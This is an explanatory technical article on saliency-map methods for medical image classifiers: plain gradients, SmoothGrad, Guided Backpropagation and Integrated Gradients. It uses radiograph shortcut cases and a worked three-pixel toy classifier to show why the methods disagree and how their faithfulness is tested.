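# Saliency Maps for Medical Image Classifiers: How the Methods Work, Why They Disagree, and How They Are Tested

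## What a saliency map is and what it is expected to show

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. In medicine the image is usually a scan, such as a chest radiograph, a mammogram or a slice of an MRI, and the classifier is a neural network that outputs a number for each disease it can recognize. Software computes the map after training, without changing the network, and lays it over the scan as a heat map, usually with red for the highest scores. Each map is for one scan and one class, so a network that recognizes fourteen chest diseases has fourteen maps for every radiograph.

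Doctors and developers want such maps because nobody can tell why a network produced an output by inspecting the network itself. The pneumonia detector that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained on chest radiographs in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) had 6,963,081 parameters. A red patch over the lower left lung can look like a convincing reason for the output while having little to do with it. The many methods for computing a map also often put the patch in different places for the same scan and the same network.

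### From scan to class score

Most image classifiers in this field are convolutional networks, which process a scan in a series of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new image, called a feature map, which is bright wherever the local pattern matches the filter. A layer with 64 filters turns one radiograph into 64 feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to that whole stack. In networks trained on photographs, the feature maps in early layers respond to lines and curves, and those in deep layers respond to complex things such as a human face or a keyboard (Tjoa and Guan, 2019, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

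Each convolution is followed by a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Without a step like this, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels. A ReLU is off when its input is negative, and a slight change in that input then has no effect on later layers.

Pooling layers shrink the feature maps by replacing each small block of values with its maximum or average. Zech and colleagues fed their network radiographs of 224 × 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer had a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 × 32 pixels. A typical network then averages each final feature map to one number, and a last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, called the class score or logit. Another function converts this score to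 a probability between 0 and 1, but most saliency methods can use the score directly.

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the labels. The labels in such a dataset usually give only the diagnosis, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the procedure does not specify which part of the image the network has to use.

The gradient is how fast the class score changes when a pixel, or an activation inside the network, changes slightly. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain it with a photograph of a cat: raise the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233, leave everything else alone, and suppose that the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score divided by the change in the pixel approximates the gradient at that pixel:

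gradient at pixel i ≈ (score with pixel i raised by δ − original score) / δ, for a small δ.

Doing this one pixel at a time for a 224 × 224 image would take 50,177 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered image. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, gets all the values from one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. These values are correct for tiny changes, but a clinician who wonders what the tumor contributed to the score is asking about a large change.

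### What clinicians and developers want from a map

A network trained only on diagnoses outputs no location, so one hope is that the map will show where the lesion is. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) lists further clinical uses: checking a decision, settling a disagreement between doctor and software, and judging how far to trust the software. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, point out in *Evaluating Explainability* that a user only has to decide whether to rely on the output, while a developer wants a cause to act on, such as an imbalance in the training data that calls for collecting more. Researchers also hope to use the maps to discover new signs of disease, according to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021).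 The same review notes a limit for all these users, which is that the map marks a region but doesn't show how the region contributes to the prediction. Red on the border of the heart could reflect the heart's size, the density of the lung beside it or a cable lying across it.

Saliency maps have the best record so far in exposing shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the data without being a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues pooled radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the radiographs by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing). A network trained to identify the hospital recognized 99.95% of the NIH radiographs. Its heat maps showed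 strong contributions from the corners of the image, where radiology technicians place a metal token.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found something similar in networks whose positive and negative training images came from separate sources. Their maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters on a film that identify the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. The maps only suggested that the network used the markers, so the researchers tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which established that the network used it.

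Some shortcuts, however, are spread across the image. Zech and colleagues examined the 49 cells of the last layer separately and found that an average of 35.7 were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression could leave such traces all over a film. A heat map is poorly suited to showing such a cue because it can only show that a cue matters by showing where it is.

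People also hope that a strange-looking map will warn the doctor of a wrong prediction. A map can help in this way without showing how the network works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an example from text classification, in which a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions without learning anything true about how the classifier arrives at its output.

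### Localization, faithfulness and plausibility

Three properties of a saliency map are easily confused. Localization is how well the map overlaps the abnormality a radiologist has marked. Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a clinician. Faithfulness is how well the map marks the pixels the classifier uses, whether or not they are medically relevant.

Terminology varies between papers. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity" and count overlap with the radiologist's marking as plausibility. Overlap is better kept separate from the impression a map gives, since a map spread over both lower lungs may look sensible for pneumonia but overlap poorly with a small box drawn around one opacity.

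Suppose a network detects pneumonia mainly from the metal token in the corner of the film, and a radiologist has outlined real pneumonia in a patient's right lung. One method produces a map that peaks inside the outline. This map counts as a hit for localization, and any clinician would find it plausible, but it is unfaithful because the lung had little effect on the network's score. Another method produces a map that peaks on the token. This map misses the outline and looks absurd, but it is faithful. If a hospital asked its radiologists to choose between the methods, they would pick the first, which hides the network's reliance on the token.

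A poor localization score is therefore ambiguous. The method may have missed what the network uses, or it may have correctly highlighted something other than the lesion that the network uses. A good score can also be hard to interpret. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, report a training technique that raised localization on brain tumors, while three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results about whether anything had improved.

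Asking experts does not solve this problem. Jin and colleagues showed six neurosurgeons heat maps for a network that graded brain tumors from four types of MRI image. One surgeon gave a map 75 out of 100 because it marked the tumor well on the FLAIR image but did not give priority to T1C, the contrast-enhanced image on which surgeons mostly rely. That score is fair as a judgment of how well the map matches clinical practice, but if the network relied on FLAIR, the map lost 25 points for correctly showing that. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also argue against using human labels in such tests, since labels record what a model should have used, and a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

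They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out, so a critic who looks long enough will find an input on which any given method goes wrong. The practical question is how faithful a method is, for which networks and on which images.

### Sanity checks and positive controls

If experts cannot judge faithfulness by eye, researchers need tests that do not depend on how a map looks. One kind is the sanity check, which a sound method must pass, though passing does not prove the method sound. Lago and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot have depended on it. But a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern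 of coloured dots would also pass, because the pattern would change with the weights.

A positive control is a test case in which the experimenter knows in advance what the map should show, so a failure to show it counts against the method. One way to get such a case is to explain a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, and compare the map with the model's actual rules. Another is to create data with a known cue. Jin and colleagues generated synthetic brain tumors, round ones to imitate low-grade disease and irregular ones to imitate high-grade disease. The tumor on the T1C image always matched the label, while the tumor on the FLAIR image matched it less reliably. The experimenter still has to check that the network uses the intended cue, because it may have learned a different one.

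Positive controls can also test measures of faithfulness. If a measure gives a low score to a map that is faithful by construction, the measure is wrong.

Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the other. A sanity check doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like, so a hospital can run it on the network it plans to use, but it can only rule methods out. A positive control can show that a method finds what it should, but usually in an artificial setting, and success on synthetic tumors may not carry over to a clinical network.

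### Two families of methods

Gradient-based methods calculate the map from gradients of the class score. Besides the plain gradient, this family includes:

- SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the scan and averages their gradient maps.
- Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass so that negative signals do not get through the ReLU units.
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the scan.
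- Blur Integrated Gradients, which does the same along a path from a heavily blurred copy of the scan to the sharp original.
- Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer and adds them up into a coarse map.

Jin and colleagues classify Grad-CAM separately, as an activation-based method, because it works on feature maps rather than pixels. It could equally be classified as a gradient-based method, since its weights come from gradients.

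Perturbation-based methods, such as occlusion, LIME, many versions of SHAP and random masking, change parts of the scan and record how the output changes. They don't need access to the network's internals, but they take many runs, and someone has to choose what replaces the removed part. Mucsányi and colleagues mention black, grey or pink pixels, or a patch filled in to match its surroundings. Different replacements can produce different maps.

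### A toy classifier

The differences between the methods are easiest to see on a classifier small enough to work through by hand. This one has an image of three pixels, a, b and c, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its class score is

z = 2 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − c.

Pixels a and b are bright signs of disease, and either one is enough. The term max(0, 1 − a − b) is 1 when both are black, which lowers the score by 1, and zero when at least one is white. Real scans often contain this kind of redundancy, such as when an infection shows in both lungs.

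Pixel c represents a region where darkness raises the score, so the whiter c is, the lower the score. It is based on pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Air looks dark on an ordinary radiograph, although this depends on the equipment. Zech and colleagues found an emergency department whose films had inverted colours, with air in white.

The formula uses the same parts as a real network. The max term is a ReLU unit with weights of −1 on a and b and a constant of 1, and the class score is a weighted sum of that unit's output and c, plus a constant of 2. In the image to explain, both bright signs are present (a = b = 1) and the region c is fully dark (c = 0). The ReLU unit therefore outputs 0, and z = 2, the highest score the classifier can give. Because the formula shows what the score depends on, the toy classifier also serves as a very small positive control.

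## Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation

The simplest saliency map is a picture of the gradient itself, which usually looks like scattered specks. Researchers have tried to make it more readable by averaging many gradients (SmoothGrad) or by changing how the software computes the gradient (Guided Backpropagation). Guided Backpropagation gives the sharper picture, but there is good evidence that this picture depends little on the class it is supposed to explain.

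### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of the class score S at I₀ and b is a constant.

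The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether such maps contain information about location by entering them in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects in photographs. They labelled the pixels with the highest 5% of map values as object and those with the lowest 30% as background. Because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a segmentation program to assign the remaining pixels by colour. With five guesses per photograph, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had used location labels in training. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, although the segmentation program contributed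 to it.

Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards its sign. In the toy classifier with a = b = 1 and c = 0, the gradient is (0, 0, −1), and the map shows (0, 0, 1). A reader can see that c matters but not whether a darker or a brighter c raises the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, in which a ball may be lighter or darker than its background. The sign was worth keeping for their handwritten digits because they were always white on black, which gave it a fixed meaning. Radiographs seem closer to the digits, since pneumonia normally shows as a white area and a pneumothorax as a dark one.

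Other display choices also affect the map. A few pixels tend to have much larger gradients than the rest, and the map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps them, for example at the 99th percentile. Some programs also multiply the gradient by the pixel value. This makes sense for a weighted sum, where weight times value is exactly what the pixel contributes to the score. But any pixel with the value 0 then disappears from the map. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which the map could never highlight. In the toy case, multiplying (0, 0, −1) by the pixel values (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 0), an empty map for an image with the highest possible score.

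### Why the map looks noisy or empty

The specks arise partly because the gradient can change abruptly between images that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to a photograph in small steps, keeping the total too small for a person to notice. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the gradient at a single pixel changed by a large fraction of the highest gradient in the image.

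ReLU units explain why this can happen. As long as the same units stay on, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the gradient is constant. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps. The toy classifier has one such switch, at a + b = 1. With b at 0.5, raising a from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the gradient with respect to a from 1 to 0. A real network has many switches, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the gradient steady across them.

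The specks may also be accurate. Smilkov and colleagues say they could not rule out that a network really depends on pixels scattered across the image. This is plausible in medical data. The hospital cue that Zech and colleagues found was spread over most of the film, so a correct map of it would look like noise.

The other problem is saturation, in which a sign has a large effect on the score overall, but small changes to it in the present image have none. In the toy image both bright signs are present, so the ReLU unit is off and the gradient for each sign is zero. Blackening either a or b alone leaves the score at 2, but blackening both lowers it to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a preprint that classifies the failures of such methods, treats saturation as a mismatch between the question and the method.

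Because of saturation, making a sign more visible in the image can remove it from the gradient map. At a = b = 0.2 and c = 0, the ReLU unit is on and the gradient is (1, 1, −1), so both signs appear in the map. Brightening them to full white raises the score from 1.4 to 2 but removes them from the map. For the same reason, an obvious pneumonia in both lungs could appear more faintly in a gradient map than a doubtful one.

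### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one image is erratic, an average over nearby images should be steadier. SmoothGrad computes this average in three steps:

1. Make n copies of the scan and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
3. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.

As a formula:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient at (x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²).

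N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The user must choose n and σ. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They got the best-looking maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, but the ideal level varied from image to image. Fifty copies require fifty forward and fifty backward passes, which is still quick for a single scan.

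Averaging reduces fluctuations that differ from copy to copy and keeps whatever is the same in all of them. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging 50 gradients reduces them to about one seventh of their size in a single gradient. A saturated sign has a gradient of zero at the original image, so it appears in the average only if the noise undoes the saturation in some copies.

That happens rarely in the toy classifier. The ReLU unit is active when a + b is below 1. In the original image a + b is 2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each pixel gives the sum a standard deviation of about 0.71. The sum therefore falls below 1 in about 7.9% of noisy copies. The gradient for a and b is 1 in those copies and 0 in the others, so it averages about 0.08. Pixel c has no ReLU unit between it and the score, so its gradient stays at −1. The SmoothGrad map is therefore (0.08, 0.08, −1),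 compared with (0, 0, −1) for the plain gradient.

The result depends heavily on the noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average gradient for a and for b | Average gradient for c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | −1 |

Pixel values in the toy image run from 0 to 1, so the recommended range of 10% to 20% corresponds to the rows for 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2 the unit turns on in about one copy out of 5,000, so averaging 50 copies would almost certainly give the plain gradient. The two signs reappear only with much stronger noise. No value in the table is the right one, because each describes a different neighbourhood of the image. Noise also weakens signs that the plain gradient does show. At a = b = 0.2, noise of 0.5 lowers their value from 1 to 0.80.

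Strong noise also makes the copies look less like scans. In the toy image, a and b are fully white and c is fully black, so noise pushes half of their values out of the valid range. At a noise level of 0.5, about nine copies in ten contain at least one impossible pixel value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range values as a separate source of noise and puts their share in SmoothGrad maps at up to 12.6%. Radiographs have many pixels near the ends of the range, such as the black air around the patient and the white metal of markers and implants. Clipping the copies to the valid range would avoid impossible values, but it wouldn't do much about saturation. In the toy case, it gives 0.07, compared with 0.08 without clipping.

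Noise can also destroy a cue that the network uses. For example, faint traces of image compression might identify the hospital on a clean film but disappear under 10% noise. SmoothGrad would then average gradients from images that no longer contain the cue.

Smilkov and colleagues originally judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye, on a random sample of 200 photographs, saying there was no ground truth for a numerical evaluation. SmoothGrad highlighted the object more coherently than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did, especially against a uniform background. For photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other, and SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best. These are reasonable things to want from a map, but a cleaner map could still be less faithful. They present their explanation for the specks as a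 conjecture.

They also found that adding noise to the training images makes the maps cleaner, and that using SmoothGrad as well makes them cleaner still. But training with noise produces a different network, so it can't help a hospital explain the one it already has.

### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* to see which patterns the deep units of their photograph network responded to. The network had no pooling layers. An existing method, DeconvNet, runs a unit's activity backwards through the layers to reconstruct the part of the image behind it. It relies on a record of where each max-pooling layer found its maximum, and without such layers it gave no recognizable images for the deep units. The researchers therefore combined DeconvNet's rule with that of the plain gradient.

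All these methods work backwards from the output and multiply by the same weights at each convolution. They differ at the ReLU units. Let u be the input that the unit received on the forward pass, and R the signal that arrives at it from above on the backward pass. For the plain gradient, R is how fast the class score changes with the unit's output. The unit then sends down:

- with the plain gradient, R if u is positive, and otherwise 0;
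- with DeconvNet, R if R is positive, and otherwise 0;
- with Guided Backpropagation, R if both u and R are positive, and otherwise 0.

Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals because they come from units that lower the activity being explained, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what raises it. They note that the result is no longer a true gradient. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a pixel as prominent only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU unit on and a positive effect at every step. Few pixels have such a path, so large parts of the map are exactly zero and the picture looks clean.

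In the toy classifier, the rule removes real evidence. When a = b = 0.2 and c = 0, the ReLU unit's input is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the unit is on. Its output lowers the score, and the signal arriving from above is R = −1. The plain gradient multiplies this signal by the weight of a, which is also −1, giving +1. Brightening a raises the score because it reduces the unit's output. Guided Backpropagation replaces the −1 signal with 0 at the ReLU unit, so a and b both get 0. The plain gradient is (1, 1, −1) and the guided map is (0, 0, −1). Pixel c keeps its negative value only because there is no ReLU unit between it and the score.

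R is −1 at this unit for every possible image, so a guided map of this classifier can never show the two signs of disease. Guided Backpropagation therefore clearly fails this positive control.

It is also possible to build the same classifier in another way:

z = 1 + a + b − max(0, a + b − 1) − c.

This formula gives the same score as the original for every image. At a = b = 0.2 it gives 1.4, and at a = b = 1 it gives 2. But a and b now also reach the score directly, without passing through the ReLU unit. The plain gradients are the same as before, while the guided map becomes (1, 1, −1) for both images. Guided Backpropagation therefore leaves out the signs of disease in one network and shows them in another with identical outputs, because of a difference in wiring that doesn't matter to a doctor.

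### Why the result looks like an edge drawing

A Guided Backpropagation map of a photograph often looks like a fine drawing of the object, with crisp outlines of eyes and fur. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that this is because the method partly reconstructs the input image. The paper proves this for a small network with random weights, which has not been trained to recognize any class.

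Consider one patch of the image, 3 × 3 pixels in size, as a list of nine numbers, y. Each filter w is also a list of nine numbers, and its unit is on when the weighted sum w·y is positive, that is, when w points at least roughly in the direction of y. If the weights are random, the filters that are on point in all sorts of directions on that side. Adding up many of them cancels the sideways parts and leaves a list proportional to y. On average,

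w over the active filters contributes c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖,

where c here is the standard deviation of the weights, ‖y‖ is the length of y, and inactive filters count as zero. The sum is a copy of the patch. The overlapping copies then put the image back together.

This only works if the filters enter the sum with positive signs, which the guided rule guarantees by removing every filter whose effect on the score is negative. In the plain gradient, about half of the filters enter with a minus sign, so the part along y cancels too, leaving random noise, which more accurately reflects a network that has learned nothing.

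To get from the patches to the full image, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have about the same length ‖y‖. This is not true of a radiograph, because it has both black and white areas. By the same formula, a random network would return a copy of the radiograph in which the faint patches are stronger than in the original.

This result depends on small filters. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, the theory requires at most around a thousand filters for a good copy. A fully connected layer, where each unit covers the entire image, would need an unrealistic number of units. In one experiment, a fully connected network with 70,000 units produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

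The proof no longer applies after training, because training changes the weights. Nie and colleagues give a less formal argument for trained networks. The first layer usually contains filters for edges, so patches without edges drop out early, and later layers remove more. The result is a partial copy of the image in which edges dominate. They also argue that the choice of class hardly matters, because units in the first fully connected layer have similarly distributed weights, so backpropagating from different units gives nearly the same picture. They show this for two randomly picked units. Units with similar distributions can still have quite different weights, so this step is more of a plausible approximation than a derivation.

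The experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. In a trained VGG-16, a standard network for photographs, the distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the guided map hardly changed. Smilkov and colleagues had already observed that Guided Backpropagation was the weakest at separating two objects in one photograph, but they did not know why.

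Nie and colleagues also compared the guided maps with a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it. The results look alike at first glance, but the guided maps leave out some of the background, so calling them edge drawings is slightly inaccurate.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in other methods that alter the backward pass. Several of these methods, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, multiply the signal at every layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that repeating this multiplication pushes all signals towards the same direction. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the signals for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), three multiplications turn them into (14, 13) and (13, 14). Once the software rescales the maps for display,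 the two classes look nearly the same. The proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, and the paper refers to Nie and colleagues for that method. But in Sixt and colleagues' own tests, Guided Backpropagation's maps also stayed the same when the last layer was randomized.

The 2025 preprint *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* objects that the earlier theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It argues that these maps represent the input information the network uses and should not be read as scores. It also notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. Nie and colleagues take a harsher view, calling the maps unrelated in principle to the network's decisions. The practical difference is small, because on either view a bright line in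 a guided map does not mean that the line mattered more for this class than a dim one.

### Ribs, vessels and devices

Nie and colleagues worked with photographs, so applying their theory to scans takes some inference. A chest radiograph is full of sharp edges, including those of the ribs, blood vessels, heart, diaphragm, pacemaker wires, tubes and any letters on the film. A method that partly copies the edges of its input will tend to trace these structures whether or not the network depends on them. A hazy pneumonia without a clear border may hardly show up, even if it determined the score.

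Vessels and ribs run through the regions where lung disease occurs, so a Guided Backpropagation map can easily seem to show that the network uses relevant anatomy. For example, the map might outline the vessels around a tumor only because vessels have edges, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the network used information about the tumor's blood supply.

Medical devices are harder to interpret because a network can use them as shortcuts. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, mention the chest tube, which can reveal a pneumothorax because doctors insert it to treat one. If a guided map traces the tube, the network may have used it, or the tube may just be one of the sharpest objects in the image. A second map, for a class to which the tube is irrelevant, can help distinguish these cases.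 If the tube is equally bright in that map, the first map is not evidence of a shortcut. Establishing that the network uses the tube still requires changing the image and checking whether the score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the laterality markers.

However, the maps also depend on the network's weights. In the chest networks that Arun and colleagues tested, guided maps changed substantially once all the layers had random weights.

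Guided Grad-CAM is meant to make up for Guided Backpropagation's lack of class information. It multiplies the guided map, pixel by pixel, by Grad-CAM's coarse map, enlarged to the size of the scan. Grad-CAM determines the region, and Guided Backpropagation supplies the fine lines within it. Arun and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the false positives of both methods. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong region, the product will too. Even in the right region, the lines still come from the guided map, which favors edges. A crisp vessel there gives a clinician no more reason than the guided map alone would to think that the vessel, rather than the hazy tissue around it, raised the score.

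### What eye specialists thought of the maps

In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) compared several methods on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section as a stack of thin layers. Ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly. Arun and colleagues cite the study and remark that they did so despite the method's limitations.

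Edge recovery probably explains the good ratings. Many retinal diseases lift, thin or break the layers, and specialists read the scan by following the boundaries between them. A method that redraws these boundaries shows specialists what they would have looked at anyway. The ratings reported by Singh and colleagues are therefore evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

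Specialists disagree about whether fine detail is an advantage. *Interpretable multimodal classification for age-related macular degeneration diagnosis*, which used OCT scans and retinal photographs, describes Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as harder to interpret than the coarse map from Grad-CAM because retinal images are already so detailed.

*Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, another study on OCT scans, is more careful about what such ratings measure. In it, 21 specialists rated on a five-point scale how well the highlighted regions agreed with the network's diagnosis, and the paper states that the results reflect clinical plausibility rather than how the model works. A rating study could go further by secretly including Guided Backpropagation maps for the wrong diagnosis. If the specialists rated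 those just as highly, their ratings would reflect how the maps look and provide no information about the network.

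## Integrated Gradients and Blur Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient measures only how the class score responds to tiny changes in the scan, so it misses a sign whose effect on the score has levelled off. Integrated Gradients picks up such signs by adding up gradients along a path from a reference image to the scan. The map therefore depends on the reference image, and the usual choice, black, is a poor one for many radiographs. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the scan, which "Attribution in Scale and Space" presents as a way to avoid choosing a reference.

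### From the reference image to the scan

When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, apply this idea to networks. Nobody can simply take a pixel out of an image, so a reference image (also called a baseline) represents the absence of whatever the scan contains. The computation has four steps:

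1. Choose a reference image x′.
2. Make a series of images that fade from x′ to the scan x in equal steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score S for each of these images.
4. Average the gradients at each pixel, and multiply the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the scan and its value in the reference.

As a formula, for pixel i:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂x_i at the image x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

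The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the scan. At α = 0.3, every pixel's value is 30% of the way from its reference value to its scan value.

In the toy classifier, z = 2 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − c, and the image to explain is a = b = 1, c = 0. With a black reference, the image at α is (α, α, 0). The ReLU unit is on until α reaches 0.5 and off after that, so the gradient for a and for b is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second. Each gradient averages 0.5 over the path, and each of the two pixels changes by 1, so a and b each get 0.5. Pixel c is black at both ends, so it gets 0. The map is (0.5, 0.5, 0), compared with (0, 0, −1) for the plain gradient.

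Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points, or steps. With m = 1, the only point is the scan itself, so a black reference gives the gradient times the pixel value, which was an empty map for this image. With 20 steps the toy signs get 0.45 each, and with 50 steps they get 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the integral. Others have needed more, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes trying up to 30,000 steps per image. For mammograms, the preprint *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) used 64 to 512 steps.

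### Completeness and the other axioms

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference in class score between the scan and the reference image. Users can check this sum to tell whether they have taken enough steps. In the toy case, the scan scores 2 and the black image scores 1, so the attributions should add up to 1, as they do in 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. With only 20 steps, they add up to 0.9, which is 10% short, so the user needs more steps.

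Completeness also means that attributions are in the same units as the class score, so an attribution of 0.5 represents half a point of the score. SmoothGrad values are average slopes and don't represent shares of the score.

However, plenty of bad maps are complete. Suppose the path brightens a all the way to white before it starts on b. By then the ReLU unit is off, so a gets all the credit and the map is (1, 0, 0), which also adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require more:

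- Sensitivity: if the scan and the reference differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel must get a nonzero value. The plain gradient fails this when the pixel is saturated.
- Dummy: a pixel that never affects the score gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same outputs for all images get the same map. Guided Backpropagation failed this on the two versions of the toy classifier, while Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for both.
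- Linearity: if a hospital averages the scores of several networks, the map for the average is the average of their maps.
- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and they have equal values in the scan and equal values in the reference, they get equal credit.

Symmetry rules out the map (1, 0, 0), since a and b are interchangeable. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also satisfy the axioms, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that all the known uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs are a decent argument for the straight line, but they don't help choose where it starts, because the axioms hold for any reference image.

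### Why black is a poor reference for many scans

With a white reference for the same toy image, pixels a and b are white at both ends of the path and get 0. Pixel c goes from 1 to 0 with a gradient of −1 throughout, so it gets 1. The map is (0, 0, 1). The white image also scores 1, so this map is complete as well.

For the same image and classifier, the black and white references thus give maps that highlight no pixel in common, and both calculations are correct. One map explains why the scan scores higher than a black image, and the other why it scores higher than a white one. The toy classifier counts a dark region c as a sign of disease. Region c is also dark in a black image, so it cannot explain any difference in score between the scan and that image.

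The same happens in any network because of the factor x_i − x′_i, which is zero for any pixel with the same value in the scan and the reference. With a black reference, a pixel that is black in the scan gets zero attribution, however much its darkness raised the score. This affects pneumothorax, which appears dark on an ordinary radiograph. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black reference for photographs of skin lesions because melanomas are dark and would get almost no importance.

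With a black reference, nearly black pixels can get more misleading attributions than fully black ones. If c is 0.2 instead of 0, the attributions are (0.5, 0.5, −0.2). The dark region looks like evidence against disease, even though a healthy patient's c would be much brighter and give a lower score. With a white reference, c gets +0.8.

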